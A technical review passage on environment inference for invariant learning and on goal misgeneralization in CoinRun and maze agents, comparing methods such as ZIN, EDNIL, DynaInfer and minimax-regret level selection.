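In one simulation, an invariant feature matched the label 90% of the time, while a spurious feature matched it 99.9% of the time in the first half of a period and 70% in the second. *ZIN* used time as $Z$ and reached 85.4% accuracy on the worst test set, compared with 85.5% for IRM with the true environments, 57.3% for ordinary training and 16.8% for EIIL.

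In another experiment, a model predicted whether people in photographs were smiling, with gender as the spurious feature. Accuracy on the worst test group was 47.6% with one auxiliary variable, 63.5% with four and 67.3% with seven, compared with 75.0% for IRM with gender labels. Training with one variable was no better than ordinary training, presumably because the variable carried too little information about how the spurious relation varied.

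A land classification task using satellite data suggests that the first condition matters too. Using location as $Z$ gave 66.1% accuracy on a new continent, while using climate gave 62.5%. *ZIN* attributes the difference to the information climate contains about the land type itself.

The proof also assumes that adding another feature never makes a violation disappear. Level fingerprints break this assumption if $Z$ is fixed for each level, because they already reveal $Z$. The guarantee therefore doesn't cover an agent that can memorise its training levels.

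### Candidate variables in a game

These conditions can be used to judge a game's variables before training. The table shows whether each candidate variable adds information about the target once the agent knows everything relevant on the screen. The entries come from reasoning, not from an experiment.

| Variable | Information about the correct action | Information about the value |
|---|---|---|
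| Seed | only if something relevant is off screen | yes |
| Generator parameters | only if something relevant is off screen | often |
| Time step | usually little | often |
| Episode length | yes, if mistakes change it | yes |

The seed is always available and lets the algorithm group whole levels in any way. But 200 seeds can be divided into two groups in $2^{199}$ ways, counting an empty group. Levels with neighbouring seeds have nothing in common, so a smooth function of the seed number wouldn't help. The algorithm would have to learn a separate assignment for each level, and with so many possible groupings it could easily fit chance differences between levels.

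Generator parameters, such as the number of platforms or the frequency of enemies, are more promising. A function of three or four parameters has far fewer ways to fit noise, and it can assign new levels to an environment. Such a function helps only if the parameters are related to the spurious relation. Hidden difficulty parameters may break the first condition, because they can affect how reliably the visible layout indicates the correct action.

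Splitting by time step can expose a background that predicts well early in a level but poorly later. It also puts steps from the same level in both environments, so a fingerprint that stays on the screen throughout the level appears in both. This split is riskier with value targets, because the time step may indicate how close the agent is to the goal.

Episode length is the worst of the four because it is known only after the episode ends and depends on the agent's actions. *ZIN* rules out variables that are direct causes or effects of the target for this reason. In Ninja, the number of steps in a successful episode determines the opening value exactly.

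### Learning the groups with several heads

Other methods group examples by the relation between input and target. Heterogeneous Risk Minimization (HRM) and its extension KerHRM assume that each environment has its own predictive function, and they use clustering to find which examples fit which function. Huang and colleagues replace the clusters with a neural network called EDNIL, which has a shared encoder $\Psi$ and a separate head $f^e$ for each environment. An example is most likely to go to the head that predicts it best:

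$$P(e\mid x,y)=\frac{\exp\big(-\ell(f^e(\Psi(x)),y)/\tau\big)}{\sum_{e'}\exp\big(-\ell(f^{e'}(\Psi(x)),y)/\tau\big)}.$$

The temperature $\tau$ controls how strongly the assignment favors the head with the lower loss. With $\tau=1$, an example on which the two heads have losses of 0.1 and 2.3 goes to the first head with 90% probability.

Three losses train this network. The first makes the heads specialise. The second discourages any link between environment and label, since otherwise one head could take all the examples with one label. The third keeps the current invariant model's average loss similar in every environment, which discourages the network from splitting the data on features this model uses. The invariant model and the inference network train in turns.

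The second loss proved essential in one test on census data, where race and sex predicted income in training but the correlation reversed in the test set. EDNIL reached 77.5% accuracy, compared with 40.7% for ordinary training. Without the second loss, the environments simply split the data by label, and accuracy fell to 41.3%. Removing only the third loss lowered it to 72.5%. In a game, the same failure would put all the jumps in one environment and all the other moves in another.

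On a version of Colored MNIST with 20% random labels, EDNIL scored 75.2% when colour was misleading, against 63.1% for EIIL. IRM also scored 75.2% when the images were split by whether their colour matched the label. The gain was much smaller on a language task with a naturally occurring bias, where EDNIL scored 54.5% on the hardest examples and ordinary training scored 52.6%.

EDNIL still depends on an assumption about which features are causal, because it starts from pooled inputs and labels. In the invented game, one head could learn to follow the background while the other learned to do the opposite, but the heads could also split on the layout in the same way. The third loss prevents a split on whichever feature the current invariant model already relies on, which could be the layout or the background.

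More recent work concentrates on the worst-case search. *Invariant Risk Minimization Is A Total Variation Model* (Lai and Wang, 2024) shows that the partition in *ZIN* can be treated as a set of weights chosen to make the loss as sensitive as possible to changes in the classifier. It also describes TIVA, a related method that learns which inputs should predict the target and which should determine the environment. In *Out-of-Distribution Generalization for Total Variation Based Invariant Risk Minimization* (Wang, Lai and Zhong, 2025), the adversary also adjusts the weight of the penalty during training. When each level has few independent samples, this could give more weight to noise as well as to real violations of invariance.

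### Assigning whole trajectories

Games produce sequences of related steps, and Liu, He and colleagues (2025), in *Environment Inference for Learning Generalizable Dynamical System*, work with data of this kind. Their method, DynaInfer, learns to predict physical and biological systems whose hidden parameters differ between environments. It assigns an entire trajectory at a time:

1. Start with one predictor for each assumed environment. The predictors have a shared part and a part of their own.
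2. Assign each trajectory to the predictor with the smallest error on it.
3. Retrain the predictors on their assigned trajectories, and repeat.

This is similar to k-means clustering, with a predictor in place of each cluster's centre. Liu and colleagues prove that the training objective never increases from one round to the next if each retraining step finds the best predictors. In the experiments, the groups quickly came to match the true environments, but the proof doesn't guarantee this.

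The experiments compared several partitions while holding the prediction method fixed. The table gives the average squared error on test trajectories for one of the three prediction methods tested. The errors for the two systems are on different scales.

| Partition | Predator and prey ($\times10^{-5}$) | Fluid flow ($\times10^{-3}$) |
|---|---|---|
| All trajectories together | 7,410 | 67.1 |
| Random groups | 7,380 | 65.8 |
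| One environment per trajectory | 49.1 | 41.1 |
| DynaInfer | 7.9 | 7.1 |
| True environments | 7.0 | 6.6 |

Random groups were almost useless, and giving every trajectory its own environment worked much better. That ranking doesn't carry over to invariance penalties, because these predictors benefit from having a separate part for each environment, whereas an invariance penalty is meant to make separate parts unnecessary.

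DynaInfer doesn't require the exact number of environments. Its accuracy usually peaked at the true number and stayed stable when the assumed number was too high. Liu and colleagues suggest adding environments until the results stop improving. Procgen may have no true number of environments, since all the levels of a game follow the same rules and their layouts vary in many ways at once.

DynaInfer infers labels to help the model adapt. At test time, the model uses the beginning of a trajectory to choose a predictor for the rest. Reinforcement learning methods that infer a hidden context usually also do so for adaptation, giving the policy the context as an extra input so that it can change its behaviour. An adversarial classifier would instead use the context to make the agent's features independent of it.

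None of the inference methods above was tested on a reinforcement learning agent when it was introduced. *Robust Machine Learning by Transforming and Augmenting Imperfect Training Data* (Creager, 2023) covers both EIIL and reinforcement learning, but in separate chapters. The method in the reinforcement learning chapter combines parts of recorded trajectories into plausible new ones to make the training data more varied, and it does not use an invariance penalty.

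### Labels for steps, episodes or levels

Applying EIIL to levels requires first choosing what gets an environment label. Labelling individual steps gives the largest contrast between environments, and the features that identify a level can then appear in both. But it also lets the search sort steps by their correct action, which is why the search penalised the layout.

Labelling episodes is a poor compromise in a deterministic game. Two episodes of the same level can differ only through the agent's actions, so separating them into different environments would mostly sort the data by those actions.

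Labelling whole levels is safer, and in the invented game it works well with unlimited data. If the reference model uses only $B$, the sign of a level's gradient depends only on $u$, so the search recovers the partition by $u$. If the reference model uses both $B$ and $K$, the search separates levels with $u=v=1$ from the rest. Each feature then agrees with the correct action 70% of the time in one environment and 83% in the other, so a single partition shows that both features' reliability varies. The IRMv1 penalty for using $B$ alone is about $0.021\lambda$, roughly half its size under the partition by $u$.

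Real levels contain few independent decisions, so a search for extremes will find differences that arose by chance. Suppose each level has six decisions and $B$ is 80% reliable in all of them. Putting levels with five or six agreements in one environment and the rest in the other produces apparent agreement rates of 90% and 61%. A causal feature that was right 80% of the time would produce the same apparent difference if levels were split this way.

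Held-out levels can show how much of such a gap is real, but only if the rule for assigning levels to environments also works on new levels, as a rule based on generator parameters can. A list of assignments for 200 seeds can't be used this way because it covers only those seeds.

### Choosing a reference and refreshing the groups

The reference model needs a target to predict, and PPO doesn't provide correct actions. One option is to train a separate reference predictor on the actions of a stronger agent, perhaps one trained on many more levels. Using the actions of the agent being trained would test only whether the reference can imitate them, including any that rely on the background.

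An early checkpoint of the reference model is a natural choice if the model learns simple visual cues before it learns the layout. A predictor that sees only the background, with all objects removed, would be safer for detecting reliance on the background. Like the colour-only reference on Colored MNIST, it requires the designer to name the suspected cue in advance.

A fully trained reference model may have memorised the training levels and make too few mistakes to sort. One could train it on half of the levels and record its mistakes on the other half, then swap the halves. This could produce many more mistakes, since Bertran and colleagues' CoinRun baseline failed far more often on new levels than on its training levels. Failures on new levels are also closer to the problem Procgen measures, although some will happen only because those levels are hard.

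As the policy improves, it reaches new parts of each level, and the original groups may no longer fit the data. Evidence on updating the groups is mixed. In the EIIL experiments, alternating between updating the model and updating the assignments brought no benefit and made it harder to ensure that the model was invariant across all the environments found during training. EDNIL also alternates between the two, and it gives less weight to environments whose assignments are uncertain.

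Frequent changes to the partition can also make the agent forget earlier comparisons. *Continual Invariant Risk Minimization* (Alesiani, Yu and Niepert, 2023) notes that IRM assumes all the environments are available at once, and reports that existing methods failed to identify invariant features when environments arrived one after another. Partitioning new data creates a similar problem if the agent discards the old data.

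One method carries forward a probability distribution over the model's parameters from one environment to the next. For training levels, it would be simpler to keep each partition fixed for many batches and store some labelled steps from the previous partition.

### Difficulty, stage of play and skill

An inferred partition may reflect differences unrelated to a spurious feature, most obviously differences in difficulty. In the earlier example, clustering levels by loss would separate the open levels from the cluttered ones, and V-REx would then penalise the layout agent.

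With value targets, the algorithm can cluster steps by stage of play rather than by level. In the 50-step Ninja level, with a discount factor of 0.99, the value rises by about 3 between the start and the point where ten steps are left, while the opening values of the two Ninja levels differ by only 1.81. An algorithm that groups steps by value would therefore put the starts of the two levels together and separate them from the endings.

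Clusters of trajectories can also reflect the agent's skill. If the agent finishes 120 of 200 levels and dies early in the other 80, its trajectories fall into two distinct groups. Once it can finish 180 levels, 60 levels have moved from the second group to the first, although the levels themselves haven't changed.

Plotting each group's average return, time step and episode length would reveal many of these problems before the penalty is applied. If the groups differ mainly in these quantities, one could repeat the search within narrower bands, such as early steps from levels that the agent usually finishes. Each band contains fewer levels, so the resulting groups are more likely to reflect chance differences.

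## Spurious features that are constant or rare across the training levels

In CoinRun, the agent starts at the far left of a level and has to get past obstacles to a coin at the far right. According to *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018), which introduced the game, the coin is the only source of reward. An agent can earn it by heading for the coin or simply by running right. The standard test levels also have the coin at the far right, so an agent that ignores it can still get a perfect test score, and the difference between the two strategies shows only when someone moves the coin.

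### Why no partition separates the coin from the wall

Suppose one predictor uses the position of the coin, and another uses the position of the wall at the right-hand end in exactly the same way. The argument that no partition can separate them is short:

1. The coin is next to the wall in every training level, and reaching it ends the episode. The two predictors therefore give the same output at every step of training.
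2. The loss at a step depends only on the output and the target, so the two predictors also have the same loss at every step.
3. An environment is a set of steps. Under any partition, both predictors have the same average loss in each environment, and rescaling their outputs changes that loss equally.
4. IRMv1 and V-REx use nothing else, so they penalise both predictors equally, whatever the penalty weight.

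An adversarial environment classifier has the same problem. The two positions carry the same information at every training step, so the classifier can't predict the environment better from one than from the other.

Inferring the environments doesn't help, because an algorithm can only regroup the same steps. Any violation of invariance that EIIL finds for the wall is an equal violation for the coin. Even perfect environment labels wouldn't show which of the two features is spurious, so this case is harder than the two worlds with the same pooled data, where the true labels were enough.

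Nor does an auxiliary variable $Z$ of the kind used in *ZIN*. Let $X_v$ be the position of the coin and $X_s$ the position of the wall. Each determines the other in training, so if $Z$ meets *ZIN*'s first condition,

$$H(Y\mid X_s,\rho(Z))=H(Y\mid X_v,\rho(Z))=H(Y\mid X_v)=H(Y\mid X_s).$$

The partition $\rho(Z)$ therefore adds no information about the target once the wall's position is known, and the second condition fails.

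An invariance penalty could still change which of the two features the agent learns, because it changes the course of training. But nothing in the data would make that change favor the coin.

### What agents do when the coin moves

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) tested this directly in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They trained PPO agents for 200 million steps on 100,000 CoinRun levels with the coin at the right-hand end, then moved the coin to random reachable places. They report that the agent "generally ignores the coin completely" and continues to the end of the level, still avoiding obstacles. They call this goal misgeneralization, meaning that the agent keeps its skills but pursues the wrong goal.

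Memorisation is an unlikely explanation because there are so many training levels. Adding another 100,000 levels with the coin in the same place would not help.

An agent that ignores the coin still runs into it quite often, so its success rate needs a baseline. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, repeated the training and tested the agent on 50,000 levels with moved coins. It got the coin in 59.13% of them, compared with 55.50% for a scripted policy that only moved right, sometimes jumping. Armstrong and colleagues think the small difference could come from the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava. Langosco and colleagues instead compared their agent with a policy that could not see the coin, and found that the agent missed the coin somewhat less often.

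The PPO agent's policy and value estimate had learned different substitutes for the coin. The policy had apparently learned to move right, and the value estimate had learned to recognise the wall at the end of the level. The value estimate was much higher there than elsewhere, and a visible coin made no discernible difference to it. When Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable, the agent ran through it all 114 times it got there, although the value estimate was highest just before the wall. Applying a penalty to actions instead of values would therefore replace one constant feature with another.

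A maze experiment from the same paper shows the problem, using colour and shape as the two features. The agent was trained to reach a yellow diagonal line, so the two always occurred together. When it later had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line, it went to the gem 89% of the time. Training did not favour colour over shape, so the preference must have come from the network or the way it learned.

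Langosco and colleagues also trained agents with the coin placed randomly in some of the training levels. Doing this in just 2% of levels greatly reduced goal misgeneralization, and doing it in more levels reduced it further. These agents used ordinary PPO with no invariance penalty. Langosco and colleagues suggest that learning invariant predictors across diverse environments might also help, but by the argument above, it could help only if the coin moves in some of the training levels.

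Varying the coin's position slightly during training may be enough. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that an agent trained with coins anywhere in the rightmost 20% of the level could find coins placed anywhere. But Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find cheese placed at random within a region in the upper right corner of a maze, and it kept using the corner as a guide unless the region was quite large.

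### Four levels out of two hundred

Two per cent of 100,000 levels is 2,000 levels, with many different coin positions, but two per cent of the 200 training levels in Procgen's easy mode is only four levels.

Suppose four of the 200 levels have a moved coin. An agent that always runs right succeeds half the time in each of those levels and every time in the others. Its average success rate is 99%, so ordinary training does little to correct it. The table gives its success rates under several partitions, and the V-REx penalty for $\beta=1$ when the loss is the failure rate. All the numbers are calculated rather than measured.

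| Partition | Success rates | V-REx penalty |
|---|---|---|
| The four levels as one environment | 50%, 100% | 0.0625 |
| Random halves, all four in one half | 98%, 100% | 0.0001 |
| Random halves, three in one and one in the other | 98.5%, 99.5% | 0.000025 |
| Random halves, two in each | 99%, 99% | 0 |
| Every level as its own environment | 50% in four, 100% in 196 | 0.0049 |

The four levels all fall into the same random half about 12% of the time, split three to one about half the time, and split two to two about 38% of the time. The average penalty over these outcomes is about 2,500 times smaller than when the four levels have their own environment.

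With one environment per level, detecting the problem doesn't depend on a lucky split, but only four of the 200 environments show it. A penalty that averages one term per environment is therefore a fiftieth of the term from an affected level. IRMv1 sums the terms instead of averaging them, but it also sums 200 ordinary losses, so the penalty is just as diluted relative to those losses. V-REx compares levels with one another, and its penalty is about 13 times smaller than it would be if the four levels were grouped into their own environment. Sampling noise from single levels also makes each of these small signals harder to detect.

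An agent can also avoid the penalty altogether by running right everywhere except in the four odd levels, where it follows a memorised route to the coin. It succeeds in every training level, so the V-REx penalty is zero under every partition in the table. A network that can memorise 200 levels can easily memorise four routes. Memorising 2,000 routes is harder, which may be one reason 2% was enough for Langosco and colleagues, although they did not test this.

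### Setting the rare levels apart

Giving the rare levels their own environment produces the largest contrast and needs no new levels, but it also changes the ordinary part of the loss, because IRMv1 and V-REx, as written earlier, weight every environment equally. The four moved-coin levels would count as much as the other 196 together, and each would count 25 times as much as in ordinary training. The failure rate that the agent minimises would rise from 1% to 25%, so the agent might learn to seek the coin even without a penalty. An experiment would need a control with the same weights and no penalty to show whether the invariance penalty helped.

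Setting the four levels apart also requires knowing which ones they are. The level generator could easily record the coin's position as a label. But a designer who thinks to record it already suspects that the agent might ignore the coin, and could simply move the coin in more levels.

Without a label for whether the coin has moved, levels could be grouped by the agent's failures, but this would also pick out levels that are just hard. Suppose the agent also fails half of its plays in ten ordinary levels. Grouping by failure then puts 14 levels together, and the coin has moved in only four of them. An agent that always heads for the coin, but is no better at the ten hard levels, still fails 36% of its plays in that environment. Its V-REx penalty is 0.032, about half that of the agent that ignores the coin, and is due entirely to the difficulty of those ten levels.

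### Giving rare levels more weight

Weighting the rare levels more heavily doesn't require a separate environment, but it raises the noise. With 50-step episodes, an easy-mode batch contains about 392 plays, about eight of them in the four moved-coin levels. If those eight plays carry half of the total weight, the weighted average is only about as precise as an unweighted average over 31 plays, assuming that outcomes vary equally in both kinds of level. Playing the four levels more often reduces this noise, but it doesn't add new coin positions.

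The weights also have to come from somewhere. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, choose levels by the agent's regret, which is the best return possible in level $\theta$ minus the return that the policy $\pi$ earns there:

$$G(\pi;\theta)=\max_{\pi'}V(\pi';\theta)-V(\pi;\theta).$$

Here $V$ is the expected return. In the example, running right has an average regret of 1% over the 200 levels but 50% in the worst ones. Training to minimize the worst-case regret therefore gives the agent a much stronger incentive to seek the coin.

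They prove two results about this difference. Suppose returns lie between 0 and 1, and training only finds a policy within $\varepsilon$ of the best average return. If the true goal and the substitute differ on at most a share $\varepsilon$ of the levels, that policy may pursue the substitute wherever the two conflict. By contrast, a policy within $\varepsilon$ of the smallest possible worst-case regret loses at most $\varepsilon$ on any mix of the levels available to the method. This guarantee assumes that the policy can observe the whole level and that the method can always find the level with the highest regret.

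Their experiments used three maze games and varied the share of levels that distinguish the true goal from the substitute. With levels drawn at random from a fixed mix, agents in two of the games pursued the wrong goal until that share reached about 10%. In the third, where the cheese usually lay on a dish, about 1% was enough to prevent this. The 2% from CoinRun is therefore not a general threshold. The threshold may also depend on how the game presents the two features. When the dish took up as little of the agent's input as the cheese, every method was fairly robust even at small shares.

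Selecting levels by regret helped in most cases. One method, robust prioritized level replay, stores the levels with the highest estimated regret and trains on them repeatedly. Another, ACCEL, also makes edited copies of stored levels. In the game where the cheese is usually in the corner, agents trained with either method learned to go to the cheese when only 1% of training levels placed it elsewhere. When ACCEL could calculate the best possible return exactly, it was robust in all three games at every nonzero share of levels without the usual pattern that was tested, down to one level in 100,000.

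Regret usually can't be calculated exactly, so a practical estimate subtracts the agent's average return in a level from the best return it has ever achieved there. This works in the CoinRun example because running right hits the moved coin half the time. The best return is 10 and the average is 5, so the estimated regret is 5. But if the coin lies on a high ledge that the agent never reaches, the best return is zero and so is the estimated regret. Something similar happened in the third maze game, where the agent collects keys to open chests. The agent was unlikely to get high returns by chance in the important levels, and ACCEL with the practical estimate did worse than random sampling.

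Abdel Sadek and colleagues found that selecting the levels with the lowest return failed, although it avoids having to estimate the best possible return. In the game with cheese in the corner, levels that no agent could solve made up about 80% of the stored levels for most training mixes. Regret-based selection avoids these levels because the agent's return and the best possible return are both zero, which makes the regret zero. However, it required extra play to evaluate levels, which roughly doubled the training time.

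*Active Curriculum Refinement for Reinforcement Learning* (Liu and Chen, 2026) arranges levels in a graph that leads from easier to harder ones. The agent first follows random paths through the graph, and later trains more in regions where its estimated regret is high. The regret estimate rises when the agent does better than its value estimate, so a coin that the agent never touches would probably not affect it either.

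### Making new levels

If every training level has the coin at the right-hand end, no level separates the coin from that position, so selecting or reweighting levels cannot help. Abdel Sadek and colleagues confirmed this in mazes. When no level in the training mix separated the goal from its usual position, ACCEL succeeded only if its edits could create such levels, for example by moving the cheese out of the corner.

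New levels that put the coin and the wall in different places change the data itself, so the two predictors are no longer identical. They can also supply many coin positions, so the agent can't succeed by memorising four routes. For a problem like CoinRun's, a small change to the generator is therefore more promising than any regrouping of the original levels. Once such levels exist, a partition could make a penalty more sensitive to the contrast between them and the old ones, but ordinary training may already be enough.

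It is hard to know what to change. A generator that moves the coin won't expose an agent that relies on another constant feature, such as wall colour. Random edits can produce variations that nobody thought of, but only in the properties they are allowed to alter. The reward must also be correct in the new levels, which Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume. If the programmer had written "reward the agent at the right-hand end", moving the coin would only reinforce the agent's tendency to ignore it. On Procgen, adding levels also breaks the rule that the training set is fixed, so the scores could not be compared with those of other methods.

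Armstrong and colleagues tried a method that used no reward from the new levels. Their agent explored 50 levels with moved coins for 50 steps each. An algorithm then compared the images with those from training and proposed two possible goals, which corresponded to reaching the coin and reaching the right-hand end. A person chose between them by looking at one example of each. After further training on the chosen goal, the agent got the coin in 71.70% of levels, compared with 59.13% for the standard agent. When the agent pursued the average of both goals, with no human choice, it got the coin in 65.42%. The result is hard to check because the algorithm is proprietary, and they tested it on only one game. The method also still needed images of levels where the coin had moved, which no partition of the original levels could have supplied.
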